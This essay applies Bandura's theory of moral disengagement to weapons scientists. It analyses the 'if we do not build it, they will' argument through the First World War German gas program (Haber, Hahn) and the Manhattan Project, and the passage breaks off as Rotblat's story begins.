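# Moral disengagement mechanisms among weapons scientists

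## Bandura's theory and how memoirs can be read with it

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the mechanisms that keep people from judging their own harmful conduct by standards they still hold. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight of these mechanisms and illustrates them with soldiers, executioners, terrorists, tobacco companies and an arms dealer. The theory closely fits the situation of weapons scientists, though they were not among his main cases. Most of them worked far from anyone their weapons would hurt, inside large organizations and under official orders. Many also did the work because an enemy was building the same weapon, which may have been a good reason.

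The rival-threat narrative justifies building a weapon on the grounds that an adversary is building it, so one's own side must build it first or match it. Versions of it appear throughout the memoirs, letters and interviews of weapons scientists from the First World War to the end of the Soviet Union. Researchers could hear it again on a secret state AI project, a classified government program to build advanced AI whose existence or purpose the government hides from the public and from other states. Such testimony is hard to interpret because a reason can be true and also let a person stop worrying.

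### Self-sanctions

Bandura argues that people acquire moral standards as they grow up. They watch what they do, judge it against those standards and their circumstances, and reward themselves with self-respect for keeping to the standards or punish themselves with guilt for breaking them. These rewards and punishments, called self-sanctions, work largely in advance, because people refrain from acts they expect to despise themselves for.

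This control operates only when something activates it, which is why people with decent standards can follow them in one setting and not in another. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) describes drone pilots who fly lethal missions during a shift and then go home to their families, with the same standards in both places. The change is usually gradual. People first do something mildly wrong and feel some discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they may not notice that they have changed. One prison guard in Bandura's 1999 article strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but by the end, he said, "it was just another job."

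Each of the eight mechanisms switches off self-sanctions at one of four points. A person can see the conduct as not wrong, play down his own part in it, overlook its consequences, or think less of the people it harms.

### The eight mechanisms

Three mechanisms change how harmful conduct looks. One of them, *moral justification*, presents it as serving a worthy purpose. The American government justified its drone campaign mainly by claiming that terrorist groups posed a continuing, imminent threat to national security. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism*, Bandura (1990) gives the example of Sergeant Alvin York, an American who registered as a conscientious objector in the First World War. York's battalion commander quoted the Bible to show him that a Christian could fight under the right conditions. York agreed after a long prayer on a mountainside, and he became one of the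 most celebrated soldiers of the war. In Bandura's reading, York's personality and standards stayed the same, and only the moral meaning of killing changed.

*Euphemistic labeling* means naming harmful conduct or its tools in words that hide the harm. The term "signature strike", for example, refers to a drone attack on people who are targeted because their behavior resembles that of militants, though the operators do not know their names. Bandura also counts the agentless passive as a euphemism, since it makes harmful acts look like the work of nameless forces. Readers of memoirs can watch for sentences such as "the decision was taken" that do not say who took it.

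*Advantageous comparison* makes one's conduct look acceptable by comparing it with something worse, or with something respectable that looks no better. Frank Terpil, a former CIA employee who became an arms dealer, supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms, he answered that the people at Dow Chemical probably had not thought about the consequences of selling napalm either.

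Two mechanisms concern the person's own role. In one of them, *displacement of responsibility*, people treat their acts as the responsibility of an authority. The review article *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* gives the clearest example, a soldier who carries out an order and leaves moral responsibility for it with the officer who gave it. Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's acts. The most useful functionary has a strong sense of duty but no sense of accountability, and works hard and well even without supervision. That description fits weapons scientists better than blind obedience does, because their work requires them to think for themselves.

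*Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when people lose their sense of personal responsibility because many others share the work or the decision. Terpil needed other people to manufacture and store the arms, get the export licenses, find false end-user certificates and arrange the shipping, and each could regard their own part as ordinary business. Once a task becomes routine, people focus on doing their part efficiently and stop asking what the whole operation is for.

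The third point has a single mechanism, *distortion of consequences*, which covers ignoring, minimizing or disbelieving the harm one's work does or may do. Terpil made a policy of not learning how his customers used his goods, saying, "I don't ever want to know that." Even without such a policy, weapons researchers can easily ignore the harm, because it lies years ahead and may never come. Compartmentation, the practice of limiting each worker's knowledge of a secret project to what that worker's task requires, can also keep them from learning about the harm, whether or not they want to know.

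The last two mechanisms concern the people who are harmed. *Dehumanization* is regarding them as less than fully human, as when governments at war portray the enemy as vermin or demons. *Attribution of blame* is holding the adversary, the victim or circumstances responsible for one's own conduct. Defenders of an air raid on terrorists, for instance, may blame the civilians it killed for failing to control the terrorists among them. Blaming circumstances may matter more for scientists, because it lets a person see his conduct as something that events forced on him.

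Bandura called justification, sanitizing language and comparison, taken together, "the most powerful set" of mechanisms for disengaging moral control, and he repeated the judgment in nearly the same words in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002). He argues that the other mechanisms only remove guilt, while these three can replace it with pride. Someone who believes that his work protects his country gains self-respect by doing it well. The argument is plausible, and it fits volunteers better than conscripts. Laboratory experiments, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, support several of the individual mechanisms, but Bandura offers no experiment that ranks these three against the other five.

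Bandura's discussion of comparison contains the passage most relevant to weapons scientists. He wrote that two judgments make violence acceptable to someone who reasons by costs and benefits. The first is that nonviolent options will not work. The second is that one's own acts, compared with "actual or anticipated threats by one's adversaries," will prevent more suffering than they cause. The word "anticipated" matters because it allows a comparison with a forecast of what an enemy might do, rather than with what the enemy has done, which is at least roughly known. Bandura did not trust people to make such forecasts fairly. Those who collect and interpret information may bend it toward the policy they favor. People also project small threats forward into large ones, as in the "domino effect" of Cold War argument. The gravity of a threat ought to decide the choice of means, but people who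 already prefer violent means tend to judge the threat graver.

### "If we do not build it, they will"

The rival-threat narrative is usually stated in one short sentence, "if we do not build it, they will." This sentence tends to combine four separate claims, each of which lends itself to a different mechanism of moral disengagement.

| Claim | Mechanism it can feed | What bears on its truth |
|---|---|---|
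| They are building it | Moral justification | Evidence about the rival's program |
| Their having it alone would be worse | Advantageous comparison | What each side would do with the weapon |
| It will exist whatever I do | Distortion of consequences | Whether others could do the same work as soon |
| They leave us no choice | Attribution of blame | Whether anyone tried defense, negotiation or refusal |

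The first is a factual claim, and it supplies the purpose. If the enemy has a program, building the weapon is defense, which is about the most respectable purpose violence can have. The second claim is a pure case of comparison with anticipated threats. It needs the first to be at least possibly true, but it goes much further because it requires a judgment about both governments. Scientists have often been better placed to judge the first claim than the second. A physicist can estimate how long a foreign laboratory would need to produce a weapon, but his physics doesn't help him predict what either government would do with it.

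The third claim shifts from "we" to "I." The speaker argues that his own contribution adds nothing to the harm, since the weapon will be built with or without him. This minimizes the consequences of his work, so it belongs under distortion of consequences. A related claim, that no one is answerable because so many people work on the project, belongs under diffusion of responsibility. In practice speakers move between the two, although the first concerns what difference the person makes and the second concerns who is responsible for the result.

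The third claim is also hard to reconcile with the second. If a scientist's work doesn't affect whether the weapon exists, it doesn't affect whether the rival has a monopoly on it either. He can say that he helped to prevent something terrible or that the weapon would have been built without him, but saying both gives him credit for the work and none of the blame. The two claims are consistent if he holds that the rival will certainly build the weapon and that his own work decides only whether his side has it as well. This position is coherent but narrow, because it fails if the rival is not building the weapon or is building it only because the scientist's side is.

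"They leave us no choice" is the weakest of the four claims, because anyone who has compared two outcomes and preferred one has made a choice. It is also perhaps the most comforting. People who say it shift responsibility for their choice to the adversary. Bandura calls this attribution of blame, in which people see themselves as "faultless victims" driven to harmful conduct by provocation. He adds that conflicts usually escalate through a series of acts by both sides, so each side can pick out a defensive act by the other and call it the start.

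The sentence contains no claim that an authority will answer for the result, that the work comes in harmless pieces, or that the weapon has a pleasant name. Secrecy, hierarchy and division of labor can supply those things with or without a rival. Dehumanization is a borderline case because "they" may be monsters or merely competitors, and the argument is stronger the more monstrous they are.

### Weighing or disengaging

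All four claims can be true, so a good theory would not treat every use of them as a way to evade one's conscience. Nuclear deterrence shows how hard it can be to tell sincere uses from evasive ones. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a superpower that believes only the threat of retaliation can reliably protect it from nuclear attack or blackmail by its rival. It has to mean the threat, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, yet it knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry the threat out. An official or bomb designer in that country has a worthy purpose and an appalling means, and may have thought hard about both.

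The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer have turned this kind of case into a general objection. They point out that people hold many moral principles and that these principles conflict. Someone who lies to save a life still cares about honesty but has judged that something else matters more. Children and adults reason this way even about invented dilemmas, where they have no stake and so no self-respect to protect, which means the need for a clean conscience can't explain their reasoning there. Yet in one study of support for military force, Bandura and his colleagues counted it as moral disengagement to agree that force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. By that standard, a person who approved of the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 would be morally disengaged. Dahl and Waltzer think that many of the people Bandura describes were morally engaged, and often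 torn. York later criticized America's part in the war. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied American weapons laboratories, objects to psychological explanations on other grounds.

They add a second complaint, which is harder to answer. To call someone disengaged, a researcher must first decide that the conduct was wrong, and psychology has no method for deciding that. So the same paragraph of a weapons scientist's memoir will read as careful reasoning to someone who approves of the bomb and as disengagement to someone who abhors it.

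Showing that a person reasoned does not settle whether they morally disengaged. The philosophy lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* argue that reasoning plausibly plays a part in most of the eight mechanisms and is probably central to justification, displacement and blame. If so, disengagement often consists of reasoning done for the wrong purpose or stopped too early. The difference between disengagement and genuine moral reasoning must then lie in how the person reasons.

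Bandura replied to Dahl and Waltzer that theories about moral reasoning are incomplete because they don't explain the gap between what people think and what they do. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether someone has weighed a principle or is using it to disengage morally. He came closer in an exchange with another critic, Peter Lee, who wrote *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017). Lee had watched British Reaper drone crews at work against Islamic State and interviewed 72 members of their community. Crews had refused shots that might kill civilians, sometimes while soldiers on their own side were under fire, and had stayed to watch a dead man's wife and children receive his body. Lee took their distress as a sign that they were morally engaged.

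In reply, Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, distinguished moral engagement in a war's mission from moral disengagement in carrying it out. When a nation decides to fight, its people may commit themselves to the cause for moral reasons. Soldiers then have to kill, and disengagement lets them do it without breaking down emotionally. The same person can therefore be sincerely committed to the purpose and disengaged while acting on it.

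This answers much of the objection. Approval of the Normandy landings may still be a genuine moral judgment, and readers can look for disengagement where it is easier to see. Believing that one's country needs a weapon is no reason to avoid learning what it does to a body, or to think of the people it is used on as vermin. When a scientist holds that belief and also does either of these things, the belief does not explain the avoidance or the contempt.

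The reply is much less helpful on moral justification itself. In his article on drones earlier that year, Bandura had said that justification, comparison and euphemism engage morality in the mission while disengaging it in the execution. The same justification can therefore do both, and he gives no rule for deciding when a good reason for the mission has become an excuse in the execution. Mission and execution are also harder to separate for scientists than for soldiers. A soldier joins a war and later pulls a trigger, but for someone who designs a warhead, joining the project and doing the work are nearly the same act, and someone else does any killing.

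### The revision test

The revision test is whether a scientist reconsidered weapons work when the stated reason for it no longer held. For example, a person who took up the work because a rival might build the weapon first should think again when it becomes clear that the rival will not. The test is not part of Bandura's theory, but it is based on his suspicion that people describe a threat in whatever way justifies their conduct. A reader can apply it without first deciding whether the weapon was a good thing.

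A little arithmetic shows what "fell away" means. Suppose that a rival's monopoly on the weapon would cost L, counting everything that the scientist thinks bad about it. Building the weapon on one's own side costs C, including the harm that it may do. The rival's chance of getting the weapon is p, and building one's own fully averts the loss. Not building then carries an expected loss of p × L, and building costs C. The rival-threat reason holds only while

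p × L > C, or in other words p > C/L.

If the monopoly would be ten times as bad as building the weapon (L = 10C), the threshold is 10%. At p = 40%, the expected loss from holding back is 4C, so building is clearly worth it. If p falls to 1%, the expected loss is 0.1C, and building is ten times as bad as the loss it prevents. The scientist has then lost that reason to build, even though some threat remains and he dislikes the enemy as much as before.

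The numbers are only illustrations, since weapons scientists probably never put values on L and C, but the formula shows which assumptions can change the conclusion. Building seldom averts the whole loss. If it averts half, the threshold doubles to 20%. Building may also alarm the rival and speed up its program. Suppose the rival's chance of success is 40% if one's own side holds back and 60% if it goes ahead, and that having the weapon averts half the loss. The expected loss from holding back is then 4C. The expected loss from going ahead is C plus half of 60% of 10C, which is also 4C. Building is therefore no better than holding back, even though the 40% chance is four times the original threshold.

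Other adjustments favor continuing. Late in a project, much of the cost C may already have been incurred, and only the remainder should count. If a twentieth of C remains, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and a scientist who finishes the job at p = 1% has not contradicted himself. But this reasoning applies only to money and labor. A weapon does its harm when somebody uses it, so the largest part of C usually lies ahead until the very end.

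A scientist can also adjust L. If he wants to continue at p = 1%, he can keep his justification by deciding that an enemy monopoly would be a little over a hundred times as bad as building the weapon, where he used to think it ten times as bad. Nobody can prove him wrong. Bandura described this problem in 1990, when he wrote that "grave threat" is a sound criterion in principle but treacherous to apply, and that judging how grave a danger may become is even more subjective than judging a present one. In a memoir, if the author's account of the enemy grows more terrible just as the enemy's program turns out to be weaker, his conclusion is probably shaping his estimate.

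A scientist can pass the test without resigning if he reconsiders, finds another reason to stay and says so at the time. Failure does not prove disengagement, because he may have had other reasons all along, been afraid to leave, or never heard the news, which can happen where officials practice compartmentation. The test depends on the chance as he understood it, and his superiors may have controlled that. Passing does not prove that he was never disengaged, since someone can leave a project on principle after years of using euphemisms and ignoring the consequences. Where the rival has the weapon and keeps it, p never falls, so the test cannot be applied.

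### What memoirs can support

To apply the test, a reader has to know what a scientist believed at a given date, and memoirs are an awkward source for that. Self-sanctions restrain people in advance, so only a reason that a scientist held before or during the work can have disengaged them. A reason that first occurs to him thirty years later may comfort him, but it played no part in his decision to do the work. It may still help explain how he lived with the result, which is closer to what Dahl and Waltzer would call coping.

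Scientists who wrote their memoirs decades later also knew how events had turned out. In 1943 they could only guess anxiously at the rival's chance of success, but by 1970 it was on record, and it is hard to remember an uncertainty accurately once one knows the answer. A writer may overstate his old fear because it excuses him, or understate it because it now looks foolish. Letters, diaries, memoranda and minutes from the time are better evidence, though their writers also had readers to persuade. A dated act that involved personal sacrifice, such as resigning or refusing a promotion, is better still.

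Memoirists may also be defending themselves. Dahl and Waltzer point out, about the tobacco executives and gun advocates Bandura quotes, that people defending themselves in public rarely admit doubts, so their silence about doubt is weak evidence that they felt none. Weapons scientists can also face the opposite pressure. Once public opinion has turned against a weapon, remorse wins sympathy, and a memoirist may remember more remorse than he felt at the time.

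Differences in who writes memoirs may mislead readers more than dishonesty does. Imagine a project with 1,000 scientists, of whom 100 were troubled by the work and 900 were not. Suppose that a fifth of the troubled scientists later write memoirs, but only one in a hundred of the others do. That makes 20 troubled memoirs and 9 untroubled ones. A reader who generalized from these memoirs would conclude that about 70% of the scientists were troubled, when the true figure was 10%. Real selection is more complicated, because it also favors scientists who were famous, lived long, changed sides, or had governments that let them publish. Statements about what "the scientists" felt therefore need more caution than statements about what one person felt on one date.

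Some mechanisms are also easier to find in memoirs than others. In his 1990 chapter, Bandura calls acting on a moral imperative a "conscious offense mechanism," and people can report what they consciously told themselves. They are much worse at reporting a question they never asked or a discomfort that faded gradually. For this reason alone, memoirs will be full of justification, and its frequency in them doesn't show how much it contributed to disengagement compared with distortion or diffusion.

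Competent readers classify even prompt and honest testimony differently. One of Lee's drone operators called Islamic State "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against," because its members executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee presented this as an entirely legitimate advantageous comparison. Bandura replied that the operator was not making a comparison and was treating the enemy as subhuman. The operator's words could fit either reading, and probably a third, that he was sincerely stating a moral reason.

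A justification in a memoir also doesn't show that the writer's self-sanctions were disengaged. Bandura quotes an American drone pilot who said that there was good reason for killing the people he had killed, but also that he went through it in his head "over and over and over." The pilot's self-sanctions were still operating even though he had a reason, perhaps a sound one.

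## German gas chemists in the First World War

In January 1915 the chemist Fritz Haber met Otto Hahn in Brussels and asked him to join a new unit for gas warfare. Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin and was known for finding a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Hahn, a 35-year-old radiochemist from the institute next door, was serving in the infantry. According to Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021), he had just spent Christmas at the front among soldiers who left their trenches to sing carols with the enemy. Hahn objected that Haber's plan would violate the Hague Convention, but by early July he was monitoring gas attacks on the Eastern Front.

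In a recollection published half a century later, Hahn described the arguments Haber had used to change his mind. One was that gas would save countless lives by ending the war sooner, with a German victory. The Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, Bavaria's civic education agency, cites Hahn for this and adds that Haber's daughter remembered the same argument. Haber reportedly also told Hahn that the French had already begun using gas.

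The claim about saving lives is a moral justification that includes an advantageous comparison between deaths from gas and deaths from a longer war. A country could make this claim even if its enemy had never thought of using gas. The claim about the French is an attribution of blame. It also addresses Hahn's legal objection, since a rule may no longer seem binding once the enemy has broken it.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. Gas could end the war quickly only if the enemy had no masks and no gas of its own, so the further the French had got with their own preparations, the weaker the argument that gas would save lives. Haber's biographer Margit Szöllösi-Janze, quoted by Friedrich and James (2017) in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, writes that he expected gas to shorten the war only if the war ended before the enemy developed protection and worse poisons.

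### What the French had done by then

The fullest account of the French program comes from Haber, who had strong reason to make it look early. He gave it in October 1923 to a German parliamentary committee investigating breaches of international law, and Haber (1924) printed it in *Fünf Vorträge aus den Jahren 1920–1923*, a collection of five speeches. When the war broke out, he said, the French army had rifle grenades filled with ethyl bromoacetate, a tear-producing liquid. It had few, and its high command had not requested them for battle. The French ordered new production in November 1914, General Joffre requested the grenades for the front on 7 January 1915, and French troops demonstrably used them in March.

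By that chronology, Haber's answer was premature when he gave it. The Germans had already fired shells containing a sneezing powder at Neuve Chapelle in October 1914, and they fired tear-gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, dates the first French use to August 1914 but gives no source. Friedrich and James give the same month and cite Haber, but the page they cite has March 1915.

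Haber may still have believed what he told Hahn. French newspapers had been full of reports about a terrible new weapon by the chemist Eugène Turpin, which supposedly killed without drawing blood. The French war ministry tested Turpin's proposals and found them worthless, but a German reader could not have known that. In the same speech, however, Haber attributed the German program to the military deadlock. He said the idea of gas arose from the shock of trench warfare after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, and that the Prussian War Ministry had ignored similar proposals before then.

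He also argued that the French and German substances were much alike. He measured toxicity by the product c × t, where c is the concentration of a gas in milligrams per cubic meter and t is the number of minutes an animal must breathe it to suffer fatal injury. A lower product means a stronger poison. In tests on cats, the product was 3,000 or less for the French liquid and 7,500 for chlorine, so the French liquid was at least two and a half times as poisonous. But a French grenade held only about 19 cubic centimeters of it, or roughly 29 grams. At Ypres in Belgium, on 22 April 1915, the Germans released about 150 tons of chlorine from cylinders. By weight, that is as much as some five million grenades held, or about two million after adjusting for toxicity. The claim that "the French began it" was perhaps true of gas in general, but hardly of its use on this scale.

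The parliamentary committee nevertheless accepted the argument, concluding that France had committed the first obvious breach and that Germany had only taken a lawful countermeasure. Schummer replies that the Hague Conventions made no exception for retaliation.

### Hahn and the dying Russians

It is unclear when Hahn first saw the effects of chlorine. Friedrich and James count him among the men who carried out the attack at Ypres, while Ouvry, a manufacturer of protective equipment, places him in Champagne that day, looking for other sites. He was soon in the east, where the Russians had little protection against gas. In his autobiography he described finding soldiers dying slowly after his unit had gassed them. "I felt profoundly ashamed," he wrote. He and his comrades tried to help the men breathe with their own life-saving devices, but could not save them.

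Hahn knew from the start that poison gas was planned for use on the enemy, and in January he objected on legal grounds. But by his own account, he felt ashamed when he saw the victims. He wrote that a soldier does his utmost to kill a stranger in the opposite trench and then "can't bear the sight" of the result. Distance had apparently protected him from self-sanctions despite what he knew, much as Milgram's volunteers obeyed more readily when they were farther from the victim.

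The sight changed what Hahn did for the next few minutes, but he stayed in gas warfare. His jobs included supervising the production of gas canisters and filling them with diphosgene, the deadliest gas he had tested. While testing masks he splashed a little diphosgene in his eye, and the following year a colleague died after his mask failed inside a cloud of gas. Early in 1918 Haber told Hahn that the war was lost. Gas could no longer save lives by bringing a quick German victory, yet Hahn stayed at his post and the attacks went on. He therefore fails the revision test on the reason Haber had given him. He may have had other reasons to stay, since the enemy was by then using gas too and an officer could not simply resign in wartime. Friedrich and James describe the original gas troops as volunteers, which weakens the excuse of military duty for joining but not for staying.

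Hahn's progression from objecting in January to monitoring attacks in July resembles the gradual change Bandura describes, but a list of duties can't show whether his discomfort faded. His memoir suggests that it didn't, since he remembered it vividly. In the English translation he moves from "I felt" to "we attacked" and then to "you do your utmost," and he concludes that war is senseless. That conclusion spreads the responsibility over everyone who has ever fought, though it may also be what he believed. He published the passage in the 1960s, after years as a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons, so his wartime letters to his wife would be better evidence of what he felt in 1915.

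### Haber's defense of gas

Haber never expressed regret. In November 1920 he told officers of the German defense ministry that gas was no crueler than flying pieces of iron. He said that it killed a smaller share of those it injured and did not mutilate. He also said that nothing suggested later illness was common, though he admitted that nobody yet had the statistics. He compared soldiers' dislike of gas to the knight's contempt for the man with a gun.

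He may have been right about the share of deaths. Friedrich and James cite a count of 90,000 killed by gas and 1.3 million injured, which means about 6% of gas casualties died. For the war as a whole, the literary scholar Gerhard Kaiser (2002), in *Wie die Kultur einbrach*, gives 10 million dead and 25 million wounded, or 29%. But the counts of gas casualties are poor. Schummer reports an estimate of 300,000 dead and about a million injured, or 23%, which removes most of the advantage. Schummer doubts these numbers too, partly because many poisons kill long after the attack.

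In 1923 Haber quoted an American official who had called gas one of the most humane weapons because only 3 or 4% of gas casualties died. That figure applied to troops with masks. At Ypres, where the Allied soldiers had none, the attack reportedly killed about 1,000 men and injured 5,000, so one casualty in six died. Haber was defending the weapon he had introduced by citing a death rate from after the enemy had learned to protect itself.

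He also told the committee that people had thoroughly exaggerated the effect of the chlorine cloud. He had once walked into one by accident, without a mask, and recovered within days, but his recovery was not evidence about those who died. He said that there was no more pleasant way to die than by prussic acid. These claims are a clearer case of distortion of consequences than the casualty figures, on which an honest person could have agreed with him. Kaiser contrasts them with the judgment of Otto Muntsch, a senior army doctor, who wrote that anyone with a spark of humanity who had seen a gas patient at the height of lung edema would stop talking about humane gas.

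Haber's reasons for defending gas also changed. Schummer points out that during the war he called gas humane because it would end the fighting sooner, and afterward because it killed fewer of its victims. The second reason became useful once the first had failed. He applied the first reason honestly at least once, in 1917, when he opposed introducing mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, before the enemy copied it. The army used mustard gas that July, the French were producing their own a year later, and Haber kept working. He continued after Germany's defeat. In the 1920s he used pest control as a cover for illegal military research, and according to Kaiser he supported Spain's use of gas in Morocco. Arguments about ending the World War or about French grenades could not justify these activities.

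### Objectors, patriotism and research

In a 1969 memoir that Kaiser quotes, the physicist Max Born wrote that many colleagues with high ethical convictions had worked on gas, and that he had felt a conflict of conscience even then. For him the issue was whether to permit poison at all, since without some limit everything would soon be allowed, and not whether gas shells were crueler than explosive ones. This is close to Hahn's first objection, which Haber had answered with a calculation about lives. Born's doubts do not clearly set him apart from Haber and Hahn, because Kaiser does not report that anyone asked Born to work on gas or that he refused, and Born added that he reached clear ideas on the matter only after Hiroshima.

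Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, is an even less certain example. The University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, a page of teaching sources, reports that she condemned chemical warfare before she shot herself soon after the attack at Ypres. Renn (2017) notes in his *Introduction* to a volume on the history of chemical warfare that historians have since questioned that account.

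Better documented objectors suffered for their views or lived abroad. The physician Georg Friedrich Nicolai condemned gas warfare in a book that the authorities seized in 1916, and he fled to Denmark two years later. The German chemist Hermann Staudinger protested from Zurich, where he was a professor. In October 1919 he wrote to Haber that chemists had a duty to warn of the dangers of modern technology. Haber replied that Staudinger had stabbed Germany in the back in its time of greatest need.

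Staudinger had written about a danger to everyone, and Haber's answer was about loyalty to Germany. Schummer argues that this confuses patriotism with ethics, because moral judgments have to be impartial and a duty owed only to one's own nation is therefore not a moral duty. That goes too far, because an impartial rule can allow every people to defend its own country. But such a rule must allow the French whatever it allows Germans. Haber relied on the same principle of impartiality when he complained that foreign newspapers had welcomed Turpin's supposed inventions and then condemned German gas.

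Schummer also identifies a confusion between research and deployment. An army uses a weapon on a particular occasion, but he argues that whoever develops it makes it available to all later users, including enemies, and shares responsibility for what they do. The history of gas supports him on how fast weapons spread. The British released chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres, and their chemists identified mustard gas within about three days of its first use. His conclusion that all weapons research is wrong is less convincing, because it gives little weight to what would happen if only the other side did the research. He compares "somebody else would have done it" to the excuse of a thief who robs an unconscious man. The comparison supports blaming the scientist, but a utilitarian also has to ask what difference the act made.

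The distinction between research and use matters less for the German gas chemists of 1915 than for later inventors. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had known all the important war poisons before 1914. He and Hahn worked out how to deliver the gas and went to the front to see it used, so neither could say that he had only done research.

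### What the rival supplied

In January 1915 Haber could blame the French and compare himself with their precedent, but the main justification for gas was victory. General Berthold von Deimling, who commanded the sector at Ypres, later wrote that he had disliked poisoning men like rats, but that scruples had to be set aside when gas might win the campaign. He did not mention French gas. An officer keeping the war diary of the German 9th Army dehumanized the enemy, writing that gas was fully justified because the Allies were fielding a mixture of races, and that it would save "precious blood." Hahn's account of the Russians contains nothing similar.

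The threat of enemy gas became much more real after Ypres, and the Germans had helped to create it. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, an army commander, had warned that the enemy would use gas too. From late 1915, a German chemist could truthfully say that Germany needed masks, and perhaps gas, because the enemy had both.

Most of the other disengagement mechanisms came from rank and organization. Haber said that nobody had ever asked him about the legality of gas and that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had evidently examined it himself. This is only a partial case of displacement of responsibility, because Haber added that he would have refused to take part if he had thought gas illegal. Falkenhayn asked for substances that would "incapacitate permanently," and the gas troops traveled to the front as "disinfection crews," a cover name required for secrecy that was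 also a euphemism. After Ypres, Wilhelm II promoted Haber from sergeant to captain. His institute grew from fewer than 20 employees to about 2,000. Many of them only checked masks and filters and could think of their work as protection, although attacking troops needed masks too.

Duty and habit probably mattered more to Hahn over time. After Haber told him in 1918 that the war was lost, Hahn could no longer justify his work by the lives that victory would save. He still had his orders, three years of practice and an enemy that also had gas, but his memoir doesn't show which of these kept him at work.

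## Los Alamos before and after the German threat ended

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the weapons. Many of those scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 without having come close to building one. The United States bombed Hiroshima 90 days later. Historians know of only one scientist, among the hundreds at Los Alamos, who had left by then because the German threat was over.

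Los Alamos suits the revision test better than Haber's case because the facts are clearer. Germany had no atomic bomb, and by May 1945 nobody at Los Alamos could still fear one. Haber's claim about French gas was hard to check in 1915, and writers still disagree about the dates.

### Who knew about Germany, and when

By the summer of 1942, German officials had made the decisions that ruled out a wartime bomb. According to a history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the British concluded by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not build a bomb during the war, and the Americans concluded the same a year later. Michael Perrin, who advised British intelligence on nuclear matters, took Groves aside in 1943 and told him of the British conclusion. Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

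He had some reason for doubt, since the Allies had no direct evidence. Houghton's dissertation describes how Army officers proposed a mission in September 1943 to get it by following the troops into Italy and questioning scientists there. The mission, called Alsos, later moved into France. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that by November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

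Groves said that until he had positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. This assumption was prudent for a general at war with Hitler. It has a weakness as a moral reason, because it means treating ignorance as evidence of a threat and rating the rival's chance of success as high until somebody proves that it is close to zero.

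Officials were already considering Japan as a target by May 1943. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a committee that discussed the first use of the bomb that month and favored a concentration of Japanese ships. The members preferred Japan partly because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the weapon. Groves recorded that he answered that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

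The scientists learned less than officials did, and later. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, an essay on a biography of Oppenheimer, reports that officials did not share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, but that people there came to understand the conclusion anyway. In a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2012 article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says he thinks Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working.

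Goudsmit himself misunderstood the plan. Early in 1945 he told a major on Groves's staff that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, "we are going to use it."

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1944 | Groves tells Joseph Rotblat that the bomb is meant to subdue the Soviets |
| October 1944 | Rotblat hears that Germany is not working on a bomb, by his own later account |
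| November 1944 | Goudsmit reaches the same conclusion from captured papers |
| December 1944 | Rotblat leaves Los Alamos |
| 27 March 1945 | Groves and the undersecretary of war agree to go ahead whatever happens to Germany |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 11 June 1945 | Chicago scientists propose a demonstration in the Franck Report |
| 16 June 1945 | Oppenheimer's Scientific Panel endorses direct military use |
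| Early July 1945 | Edward Teller declines to support Leo Szilard's protest |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests the first bomb in the New Mexico desert |
| 17 July 1945 | Szilard and 69 others date their petition to the president |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |

A scientist who kept working before 8 May might honestly have feared a German bomb. Compartmentation can't excuse anyone who kept working after that date, when ten weeks of intense work remained before the test.

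### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He told his story in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project," part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints as *Rotblat Account*. He told it again in 1989 to the historian Martin Sherwin, in the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

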